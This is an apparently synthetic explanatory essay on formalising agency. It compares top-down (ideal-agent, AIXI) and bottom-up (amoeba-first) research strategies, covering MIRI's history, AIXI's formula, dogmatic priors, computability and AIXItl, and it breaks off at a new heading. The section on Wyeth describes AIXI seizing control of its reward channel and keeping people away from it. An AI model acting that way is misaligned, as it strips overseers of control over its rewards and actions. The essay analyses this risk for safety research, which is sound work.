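# Top-down and bottom-up strategies for formalising agency

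## The two strategies and the origin of the dispute

Agency is a system's capacity to act on its surroundings in ways that serve some end. People have it, and most researchers think animals and some kinds of software have it to some degree. Economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence each have mathematical models of agents that work well enough for their own purposes. Researchers in a small field called agent foundations want a more general theory of what any agent is, what it must contain and how it will behave. Much of their motive is practical. Many accounts of how AI could do serious harm involve a powerful agent pursuing a goal nobody wanted it to have, and these researchers hope a better theory would help with such systems.

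A theorist has to begin with some example of an agent, and the choice of example shapes much of the resulting theory. One option is a perfect chess player. From any position, it traces every possible continuation to a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. The player always picks a move that keeps the best result available. This definition fits in a few lines and determines the player's choices except where moves tie, but no real machine could carry out the procedure, because chess has far too many continuations to trace.

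The other option is to start with an amoeba moving towards food. This single cell creeps towards stronger chemical traces of food, and a biologist can watch it do so without anyone having to define it first. But nothing under the microscope is labelled "goal" or "belief", and the biologist has to work out which of the cell's thousands of chemical reactions matter to its being an agent.

The *top-down strategy* starts from something like the chess player, an ideal agent, and weakens the assumptions about that agent until it could exist. The *bottom-up strategy* starts from something like the amoeba and generalises to a theory of all agents.

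### Some vocabulary

In the textbook definition, an agent receives observations from an environment and sends actions back. This definition requires little, and some writers add conditions. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, describe a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues with three conditions: an agent must establish its own individuality, its interaction with its surroundings must be asymmetric, and that interaction must be subject to some norm, so that it can go well or badly for the system. Bacteria meet these conditions, which do not require mental states.

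A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action, $\pi(h)$, for every history $h$ of actions and observations. The chess player's policy gives a move for every legal sequence of earlier moves. A theorist could in principle write down a policy for the amoeba too, by listing which way it moves after each series of chemical contacts, even if nothing inside the cell resembles that list.

*Expected utility* is the usual standard for ranking actions when their results are uncertain. A utility function $u$ gives each outcome $o$ a number, and the expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

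$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Suppose a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A move that wins with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6, which is higher than the ½ from a move that guarantees a draw.

An *ideal agent* makes the best choice given its evidence, with no limit on computation. A *bounded agent* has limited time, memory and computation, as all known agents do. A problem is *computable* if some program solves it in a finite number of steps, however many, and *uncomputable* if no program does. Perfect chess is computable because the rules force every game to end, but it would take far too much computation to be practical. The standard example of an uncomputable problem is deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually stop. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment by simplicity and maximises expected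 reward, is also uncomputable. A theorist who starts from AIXI therefore has to find first a computable version and then one that a physical machine could run.

The last two terms concern where the agent is. An *agent-environment boundary* divides the world into an agent and everything else, with observations and actions crossing between them. The rules of chess provide such a boundary by defining what counts as a move, and no move can directly alter the player's memory. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it acts on and made of the same material. An amoeba is an example. Molecules constantly pass through its membrane, so anyone modelling it has to decide where the cell ends and which exchanges are observations, which are actions and which are only chemistry.

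### How the dispute arose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work in agent foundations. In December 2020, its *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had made limited progress and that its leadership was looking for more promising ones. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

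The news prompted a forum user to ask, *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?* Believing that MIRI had given up on its main approach to understanding agency, the user asked for others and remarked that the mathematical analysis of thought experiments could hardly be the only one.

This was partly a misreading. Someone at MIRI replied that the organisation was scaling back only the 2017 directions and was still working on agent foundations and embedded agency. The abandoned project instead sought new foundations for building AI systems that people could align (that is, get to pursue what people want), without relying on the gradient-descent methods behind modern machine learning. MIRI had also kept most of that work private. The project's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether one can model real agents by weakening models of ideal ones, even though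 it started the dispute.

The terms of the dispute come from one of the answers, *“Bottom-up” agent foundations*. It described existing work as starting with highly idealised agents and trying to make them gradually more realistic, and proposed starting instead with models of very simple optimising systems that exist in the world. This would begin as a kind of theoretical biology, moving from viruses to cells to many-celled organisms, and might continue into a theoretical sociology. According to the answer, much of this would not carry over to AI, but some might. For example, a body that suppresses cancer stops its own parts from pursuing ends that conflict with those of the whole.

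A later forum post argued that nobody can understand human agency without understanding amoeba agency, because the two differ in quantity, not in kind. Its author also wondered why so much research on embedded agency dealt with humans and so little with anything simpler.

The most useful reply came from a commenter who agreed about the blind spot but could see why it had arisen. In the commenter's admittedly crude account, MIRI and others had begun with agents such as AIXI and then tried to "downsize" them until they fitted into the universe. The commenter's example was the logical inductor, a procedure for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It needs an enormous amount of computation, but an ordinary computer could run it in principle, whereas no computer could run AIXI. The commenter thought this plan reasonable because a developed theory of ideal rationality already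 existed, and saw a real danger that an "amoeba-first" strategy would produce a pile of facts about amoebae. But the downsizing plan seemed to have stalled somewhat, and researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had been moving towards the amoeba-first strategy.

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and John Wentworth, whose own programme starts from low-level causal models of the world, disagreed about how much to infer from MIRI's slow progress. Garrabrant maintained that MIRI had always been after a theory of agency in general. He said it had studied artificial agents that act only on what they can prove because researchers could establish results about them, and that nobody there had supposed real agents were like that. Wentworth granted that a general theory had been in the background but denied that it had been the main target for most of MIRI's history, so he did not think slow progress showed that such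 a theory was especially hard to find. Garrabrant proposed in reply that MIRI's record should count at least as heavily as if it had pursued exactly Wentworth's goal for half as long. He added that this was still not much evidence, since an average of only about four publicly visible researchers had worked on the problem over the preceding decade. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat the history as decisive evidence about either strategy.

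### Normative and descriptive models

Matt MacDermott divided the field differently while taking part in a training programme for alignment theorists. He distinguished *normative models* of how an agent ought to reason or choose from *descriptive models* of how actual agents behave or are built. He thought the two were becoming separate bodies of work with different hopes. The ambitious normative hope was to understand ideal agency so well that people could build a safe general AI by hand, though he thought this hope had faded as mainstream AI advanced rapidly. The ambitious descriptive hope was to take a description that doesn't mention agents, such as the weights of a neural network or a cellular model of a squirrel, and identify any goals and beliefs in the system.

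He also set the problems of the two branches side by side. The left column below comes from *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays by Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski on what goes wrong when an agent like AIXI is part of its world. The right column is MacDermott's own suggestion.

| Problem for an agent trying to be ideal | Problem for someone modelling real agents |
|---|---|
| Decision theory: should a choice turn on its causal effects, on the evidence it gives, or on its logical implications? | Input and output channels: which physical events are observations and actions? |
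| Embedded world-models: how can a small part of the world model the whole? | Internal components: what are goals and world-models mathematically, and what else do agents contain? |
| Robust delegation: how can an agent make sure that its successors share its goals? | Future agents: how far do goals pass from an agent to its later selves and successors? |
| Subsystem alignment: what if the agent's parts have their own agendas? | Subagents and superagents: when does a group of agents count as one agent? |
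| No counterpart | Identifying agents: which parts of the world contain agents, and how close do they come to the ideal? |

MacDermott then classified decision theory, logical induction and infra-Bayesianism as normative. Infra-Bayesianism is Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. He classified Wentworth's programme as descriptive, along with Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a formalism in which one world can be divided into agent and environment in many ways. He said the division could also be called top-down versus bottom-up, but he was not sure it was a natural way to divide the subject. MIRI, the supposed home of the top-down strategy, had picked out Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of 2020, so by his classification it had done both normative and descriptive work that year.

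Equating normative with top-down works as a rough guide to who works on what, but it fails as a definition because a model's purpose is different from the order in which a theorist builds it.

Take a chess computer with a fixed processor, a fixed memory and three minutes for each move, and ask which program would score best on it. The question is normative, since it concerns what the machine ought to run, yet it starts from a limited physical device. Theorists call the property in question *bounded optimality*: an agent has it if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. In symbols, if $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run and $V(\ell, M, E)$ is the expected utility that program $\ell$ earns on $M$ in environment $E$, the bounded-optimal program is

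$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

Exhaustive search, which would win any contest without a clock, is simply not in $L_M$.

Descriptive work can also rely on an ideal. For chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, programmers have computed perfect play by exhaustive search and stored the results, so a psychologist can count how often grandmasters make a move that gives up a forced win. That study would describe real players by comparing them with perfect play. The causal incentives approach, one of MacDermott's own descriptive entries, is similar. Researchers draw a causal diagram of a situation such as a training setup, calculate which decisions would maximise expected utility in it, and use the result to predict what agents in that situation have an incentive to do.

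MacDermott's best argument for keeping the two purposes apart is also about chess. Building a perfect chess algorithm is a different task from summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays, and someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules. Garrabrant was less convinced that the two purposes are cleanly separate. He suggested that agency could be defined as the route by which principles about what a system should do become facts about what it does. Wentworth answered that anyone who starts with the principles will overlook things. In his view, evolution and training tend to find solutions that still work when their details vary a little, which probably explains why organisms and trained networks are modular. No principle of ideal choice would lead a theorist to expect this, since a fragile optimum is just as optimal as a robust one.

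Some philosophers of physics, including Barzegar and colleagues, use "top-down" differently, to mean starting from a general definition of agency, which need not involve an ideal agent.

### Where the sides part

With the labels sorted out, the two strategies still differ over three questions.

It is not always clear whether a limited agent is an approximation of an ideal one. A chess program that looks twelve moves ahead seems to be a cut-off version of exhaustive search, but it is much less clear what the amoeba would be a cut-off version of. The question came up in the discussion of a later forum essay, *We are confused about agency*. Its author thought that maximising expected utility works well for ideal agents and did not expect a very clean theory for bounded ones. A critic replied that a proper theory of agents with bound $b$ should turn into the theory of unbounded agents as $b$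 grows without limit. The author agreed that this would be true if a clean theory of bounded agents exists, but said it does not show that one does.

Models of ideal agents, such as AIXI, usually include a utility function and a separate model of the world. Natural selection shaped the amoeba, and training shapes neural networks, without anyone specifying these parts. Selection theorems, which describe the properties a system must have if it survives a given selection or training process, might show that the parts appear anyway. If so, starting from amoebae could lead to much the same components as starting from AIXI.

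The commenter who coined "amoeba-first" found it plausible that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would resemble AIXI more than it resembles an amoeba. If so, an ideal like AIXI could be a poor model of every agent now alive and still a good guide to the AI systems that worry people most. Stronger chess programs do throw away fewer won positions, almost by definition. But chess has a fixed board and an agreed score, so this pattern may not extend to agents like the amoeba, which have neither.

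## The case for starting from an ideal agent

Unlike a perfect chess player, most agents don't start out knowing the rules of their environment. AIXI is the ideal for an agent in that position. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) built it from two existing theories. Sequential decision theory covers what an agent should do when it knows how likely each result of its actions is. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction covers how to predict when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter himself calls the approach top-down in the paper's subtitle, "A mathematical top-down approach".

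### How AIXI chooses

In each cycle $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to its environment, which then sends back a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$ containing an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can by some final cycle $m$. The environment supplies the reward because, in Hutter's picture, it includes people, who want to decide what counts as good.

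Suppose first that the agent knows the probabilities. It can then plan backwards from the last cycle, where it would take the action with the highest expected reward. Knowing that, it can put a value on each action in the cycle before, and so on back to the present. The chess player plans in a similar way, but assumes the opponent will make the best reply, whereas this agent averages over the environment's possible responses. Hutter doesn't claim that this part is new. He saw two remaining problems: the agent doesn't know the probabilities, and the planning takes far too much computation.

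AIXI solves the first problem but does not address the second. Its hypotheses about the world are all the programs that read actions and print percepts. The universal prior gives a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, the probability of producing it with $n$ tosses of a fair coin. AIXI learns only by discarding programs whose output differs from the percepts it receives, which leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

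Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward under this mixture of programs. If all rewards up to cycle $m$ count equally, their definition unrolls into one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{p\,:\,e_{1:m}\,\sqsubseteq\, U(p,\,a_{1:m})}2^{-|p|}$$

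It is easiest to read from the right.

- $p$ is a program and $|p|$ is its length in bits.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(p, a_{1:m})$ is what it prints when it runs $p$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- $e_{1:m} \sqsubseteq U(p, a_{1:m})$ means that the printout begins with exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The last sum is therefore the total weight of the programs that fit both the actual history and one imagined future.
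- $r_t + \cdots + r_m$ is the reward AIXI would collect in that future.
- Each $\sum_e$ runs over every percept the environment might send, and each $\max_a$ picks the best action AIXI could take at that point. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself where a $\max$ would return its value.

Strictly, one should divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history so far. This total is the same for every candidate action, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is chosen.

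### A small example

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, and one cycle remains. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI can take action A or action B, with these rewards:

| | 3-bit program (0.8) | 5-bit program (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Action B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 |

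AIXI takes A. Now suppose that, just before choosing, it observes something the 3-bit program would not have printed. This rules out the 3-bit program and raises the 5-bit program's weight to 1. Action A is then worth 0 and action B is worth 1, so AIXI takes B.

The example also shows why the sum over programs has to come last in the formula. Picking the best action for each program and then averaging would give 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, the score of an agent that already knows which program is running. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) prints the formula with the sum over environments outside the later maximisations. Taken literally, that version gives the agent this knowledge from its next cycle onwards.

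When many cycles remain, AIXI also explores, though its formula has no term for exploration. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, explains that an action has a higher expected reward if it reveals which program is running, because AIXI can then make better choices later. AIXI does not value novelty for its own sake, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment.

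No agent earns a higher average reward than AIXI across all computable environments when they are weighted by the universal prior. This average is the Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of intelligence, so AIXI has the highest score by definition. An agent designed for one particular environment can still earn more reward than AIXI there. Both AIXI and the score are uncomputable.

### Unbounded analysis

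Advocates of *unbounded analysis* argue that a formula can be useful even if no computer can evaluate it. Unbounded analysis means working out how to solve a problem given unlimited computing power before asking how to solve it with a real machine. Its advocates often illustrate it with the history of chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton that played chess. He argued correctly that it had a person inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. Poe reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows from the one before, and he allowed that Charles Babbage's calculating machine worked this way. But no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's reply is uncertain too. Poe had noticed the branching of possible moves, which is what makes chess hard to compute. He didn't see how a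 machine could deal with it, and a faster machine would not have helped him.

In 1950, in the first paper on computer chess, Claude Shannon described the exhaustive search by which a perfect player would choose its moves. He then proposed that a real machine search a smaller tree and judge the positions at its edge by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, after researchers had added several further ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

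Advocates of unbounded analysis conclude from this that someone with an unbounded solution can still be 47 years away from a working program. They also draw a stronger conclusion, that someone who couldn't solve a problem even with infinite computation is confused about what the problem is. Hutter makes nearly the same point about AI in general. He writes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because it is hard even to say precisely what those problems are. He offers AIXI as a definition of the AI problem. The advocates think that making an AI safe is still at the stage chess was at in Poe's time, because nobody could write a program that would be a *nice* AI, even for an impossibly large computer.

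The chess story supports this only up to a point. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did their work on what computation is between Poe's time and Shannon's, and the advocates themselves credit that work with much of Shannon's advantage. Chess also has rules and a score, so Shannon didn't have to define the problem. Recent AI has not followed the same pattern. Genewein and colleagues concede that modern developments drew little on the theory of AIXI, and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build a combustion engine. Engineers have built programs that hold a conversation without anyone first defining an ideal conversationalist. So people can evidently build capable systems without an unbounded solution. But they may not understand what they have built, which is still a considerable argument for starting from an ideal agent for someone worried about safety.

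The same advocates admit that because nobody can run the code, mistakes that a test would catch can survive for years. A theorist can also simplify away the very thing that was confusing, so the advocates treat a paper that was too easy to write as a warning. Suppose the problem is how an AI could build a successor and be confident that it will keep the same goals. With unlimited computation, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and look at what it does. But this only works if the AI is bigger than its successor, and the point was to understand an AI that builds something at least as capable as itself. The advocates respond by turning whatever went missing into a new requirement, in this case that the AI must be able to approve a successor without predicting its every action. Their next attempt had the AI search for formal proofs about its successor. This was no more realistic, but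 they didn't know how to solve it, and took that as a sign that some of the real difficulty was still there.

Another mistake is to hide the difficulty in an undefined term. AIXI sits behind a sealed boundary that only actions and percepts cross, whereas a robot can drop an anvil on its own computer. A theorist might try to cover this case by saying that the agent maximises its expected reward plus a quantity $R$, which stands for every effect of its actions on its own hardware. Nobody knows how to calculate $R$, so the formula does not solve the problem. The advocates' test is whether one could write the program given only an unlimited computer, with no oracle to supply the missing number. They regard AIXI as a watershed because it passes this test inside its sealed boundary, though it fails once the agent becomes part of its world.

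### A ready-made ideal, and a model of something very capable

Other arguments for the top-down strategy depend less on analogies with chess. One, which the commenter who coined "amoeba-first" also made, is that decision theory already supplies a developed ideal. AIXI illustrates how far a theorist can get with that ideal. Hutter took the planning from decision theory and the prior from Solomonoff, and his main step was to use that prior in place of the true probabilities that the planning requires. Someone who starts from the amoeba has no comparable theory to build on.

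Genewein and colleagues give a more formal version of the same commenter's suggestion that a superintelligence might resemble AIXI. They propose reducing uncertainty about superintelligence either by extrapolating from today's systems, though superintelligence may turn out to be very different, or by using AIXI as an upper bound. In their account, AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score, which increasingly powerful systems could approach but not reach.

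A policy can score highly without resembling AIXI much, though. Leike and Hutter prove that a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Such a policy needs no model of the world and no plan. It can take AIXI's first $k$ actions from a table and then repeat one arbitrary action for ever, because rewards far enough in the future hardly count.

Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI theory and also co-wrote the DeepMind report, defends ideal agents differently. In *Modeling versus Implementation* he separates researchers who want a theory they can eventually turn into code from those who want a model of a very capable agent, whoever builds it and however it works inside. He puts Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy in the first camp and himself in the second. For his purpose AIXI only has to work where he applies it. It doesn't have to be "the true theory of agency", and he doubts that there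 is one. AIXI is uncertain about facts but has unlimited computation, which seems to him roughly right for an agent much smarter than anything it has to deal with.

In Wyeth's example, AIXI plans only to maximise the sum of the numbers on its reward channel. If its designers send a high number whenever it does useful work, it will do useful work for as long as that is the best available way to get high numbers. It would get more by taking over the channel and then keeping people away from it, so Wyeth concludes that AIXI probably seizes control of the reward mechanism by default. He likes being able to see which assumptions produce this result. One of them is that the agent explicitly plans for reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning differs here because it uses reward to train a system that then carries out whatever behaviour it has learned.

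The theory also doesn't require this assumption. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to other utility functions and shows that rewards can be removed altogether, so that environments produce only observations. An optimal policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning roughly that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. The conclusion about seizing the reward channel therefore applies to agents that want reward and doesn't follow from ideal rationality alone. This does little to weaken Wyeth's use of it. He is comfortable using an abstract model to predict why a safety plan will fail, because one clear failure is enough. But he thinks that concluding a plan will work requires a model that still holds after a vast increase in intelligence, which is why he prefers models that have already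 "taken the limit".

One commenter on Wyeth's essay preferred to think of a spectrum. At one end, researchers prove theorems about the exact code they run. At the other, they study something like AIXI, which bears little resemblance to any real system, and hope that real systems share its properties. The commenter thought safety work should get as close to the code as possible, and that models like AIXI were useful for demonstrating threats, for checking a theory's direction, and as a backup. Wyeth replied that getting close to the code seemed unrealistic. Another commenter asked about an agent that knows its utility function is imperfect and tries to improve it, which AIXI does not do. Wyeth answered that a powerful optimiser can break any abstraction that is slightly wrong, and that he didn't think learning values would immediately fix this.

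### How much depends on the prior

Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters and wrote of "strong arguments" that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Twelve years later, he and Jan Leike showed that AIXI does have a parameter, which can matter enormously.

The parameter is the universal machine $U$. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and choosing a machine in effect means choosing a language. If the two programs in the earlier example swapped lengths on another machine, their weights would become 0.2 and 0.8. Action A would then be worth 0.2 and action B 0.92, so AIXI would choose B from the start.

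For pure prediction this is a small problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so changing machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. A Solomonoff predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits, and changing machines adds at most a constant to that number. The predictor receives the same evidence whatever its prior, and that evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. An agent's evidence, however, depends on its actions. This causes no trouble in the small example, because either action would show AIXI which program is running, and it would lose one cycle to a bad prior. But Leike and Hutter construct priors from which AIXI never recovers.

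They call their worst case the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of programs, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$ and pays 0 for ever after the first departure. Now choose the machine so that, for some small number $\varepsilon$, the relative weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If total value runs from 0 to 1, the most that AIXI can expect from departing is

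$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;<\; \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that comes to about 0.0099. AIXI will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It also never finds out that it is wrong, because the two environments give the same predictions about percepts while it follows $\pi$, and so no observation can shift weight from one to the other.

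A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very badly. When AIXI is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, such a prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. AIXI's Legg-Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible when it is measured with a different machine from AIXI's own, and on a suitable machine an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy is one that AIXI would follow on some machine. In Wyeth's example, the prediction that AIXI seizes the reward channel therefore needs a premise about the prior, because an AIXI that is dogmatic about a policy of leaving the channel alone would leave it alone.

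Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the indifference prior, is less worrying. Its machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program to scramble the agent's $m$ actions. The actions then make no difference to the percepts when averaged over all programs, so every policy is equally good. But this machine has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent runs for more than $m$ cycles, so the prior is easy to dismiss as unnatural.

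Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but it also doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, and Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival beats a policy $\pi$ in this sense. At some point in some history, the two choose different actions. There is a computable environment, called a "buddy environment" for $\pi$, that plays out that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and 0 forever if it does anything else. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it can't beat $\pi$. Leike and Hutter conclude that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the machine,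 though they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard.

One response is to make the agent explore more than it would by acting on its beliefs alone. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. They are not enthusiastic about it, because the guarantee requires BayesExp to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the guarantee by walking into a trap, where rewards are low but acting optimally is easy.

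Another response is to look for a natural machine and rule out the strange ones. A 2010 attempt by Markus Müller failed because the distribution over machines he was looking for doesn't exist. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short interpreters, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. The requirement may not exclude much anyway. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine needs only about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits to imitate the normal one, or about seven bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The number of extra bits the normal machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, so it is small for a policy of doing nothing.

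Wyeth doesn't think the result is an obstacle. How simple an idea looks depends on the language used to express it, so he finds it unsurprising that a choice of machine encodes some knowledge about the world. He also thinks it reasonable for an agent not to explore when it believes exploring is too risky. Like Leike and Hutter, he points out that AIXI does learn to predict the results of the actions it takes. He suggests giving AIXI a long record of interactions to learn from, so that it doesn't have to discover everything through its own choices.

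This works well against the dogmatic prior as described, because a single recorded departure from $\pi$, followed by any positive reward, permanently rules out $\nu$. But the theorem covers every computable policy, including "repeat the actions in the training record, then do nothing", so for any fixed record there is a prior that survives it. Such a prior would have to be made to fit the record, though, and nobody has a reason to build one. Wyeth's reply seems adequate for anyone who wants AIXI as a model of a capable agent with sensible beliefs, but it gives up the claim that the formula alone determines the ideal agent. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Wyeth, now accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a remedy, they suggest training an approximation of AIXI on as much data from interesting sources as people can collect.

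## Cutting the ideal agent down to finite computation

AIXI would still be uncomputable with a better prior. Researchers have cut it down in stages, from a version that a computer could approximate ever more closely given unlimited time to one that learned a simplified Pac-Man on a workstation. At each stage they gave up part of what made AIXI ideal, and the guarantees became weaker or narrower.

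### How uncomputable AIXI is

Some uncomputable problems are closer to being computable than others. One of these is deciding whether a program will eventually stop. A computer can simulate the program, printing "doesn't stop" as its guess until the program stops, then switching to "stops". The guess changes at most once and is right in the end, though someone watching may never know whether it is final. A problem is *limit computable* if some program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. Some harder problems are not even limit computable, and logicians rank them in levels called the arithmetical hierarchy.

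Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approach it and it is useless as a guide to practical research. They then prove that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an agent that runs forever, is not limit computable.

One obstacle is ties. Suppose actions A and B have exactly the same expected reward. A computer can only calculate better and better estimates of the two rewards, and which estimate is higher may keep changing, so the computer may never settle on an action. Accepting any action whose expected reward is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best solves this. The computer can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than, say, $\varepsilon/2$, and it stops switching once the estimates have nearly converged.

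The other obstacle is that some programs in AIXI's mixture print a few percepts and then nothing more. Hutter's original definition takes a limit over longer and longer futures, so it counts only rewards from futures that never end. Computing it would require determining which programs print forever, which is harder than determining whether a program stops. Leike and Hutter instead define value recursively, one cycle at a time, so rewards received before the percepts run out still count.

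Their upper bounds for agents with discounted rewards and no final cycle are as follows.

| Agent | Exactly the best action | An action within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the environment's probabilities | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, recursive definition | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |

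An agent that already knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal action, given enough time. Even the nearly optimal version of AIXI is uncomputable because it has to learn its environment. A companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), ranks several versions of the universal prior by computability. Predictions from the standard version are limit computable, but those from a version that leaves out programs that stop printing are not. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a limit-computable agent based on the exploring agent BayesExp.

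So an agent that gives up only $\varepsilon$ of expected reward can be limit computable. Its designers can interrupt it at any time and get an action, but however long it has run, they cannot tell how far that action is from the best one.

### AIXItl: the best program with a proof

Hutter had already proposed a version with a definite running time. He considered the obvious approach of keeping AIXI's formula and dropping every environment program that is too long or too slow, but found it practically useless because the agent still plans by exhaustive search. In chess, it would play at least as well as any exhaustive-search player that uses time $t$ per move, but such a player is very poor when $t$ is reasonable.

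AIXItl instead puts the limits on the agent. It looks for the best policy among all programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. To compare them, Hutter has each program output a rating along with its action. The rating is an estimate of the reward that the program will go on to collect. A bad program could simply print an enormous rating, so AIXItl only admits programs for which there is a proof that the rating never exceeds the program's true expected reward under AIXI's universal mixture. The procedure is:

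1. Before the first cycle, go through every string of up to $l_P$ bits. Keep those that are valid proofs, in some fixed logical system, that a particular program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for $t$ steps. A program that hasn't produced an answer by then gets a rating of 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest rating, receive the next percept and return to step 3.

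Hutter proves that the resulting agent is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within these limits that has such a proof, meaning that the agent's rating is always at least as high. This guarantee is much weaker than AIXI's, which concerns expected reward itself. AIXItl would pass over a program that acts brilliantly but can't justify its actions in favour of a mediocre one with a good proof. It can also switch programs from one cycle to the next, and Hutter points out that a chess player usually finds it hard to take over someone else's strategy mid-game.

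The cost per cycle is of order $t \cdot 2^l$, because there are about $2^l$ programs to run for $t$ steps each. Suppose $l$ is 40 bits, the length of five characters of ordinary text, and each program gets a microsecond. One action then takes

$$2^{40} \times 10^{-6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 13\ \text{days}.$$

With $l = 100$, still only about twelve characters, one action takes roughly $4 \times 10^{16}$ years. The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program itself, so $l_P$ has to be much larger than $l$. AIXItl runs this search only once, but Hutter acknowledges that it takes far longer than running the agent for any reasonable number of cycles.

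His encryption example shows how much ability the limits can remove. A common method of encryption relies on publishing the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. AIXI can learn to read them after very little experience, because the decoding rule is short and AIXI has unlimited computation. AIXItl could do so only after an infeasibly long setup, so in practice it cannot read them at all.

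Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as the three limits grow. He admitted that he seemed to have moved the AI problem to a different level, but thought it a real achievement to have reduced it to questions about computation. That is a fair claim about theory, but as an engineering proposal AIXItl amounts to exhaustive search, and Hutter thought it could be implemented directly only in toy environments, if at all.

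### An approximation that ran

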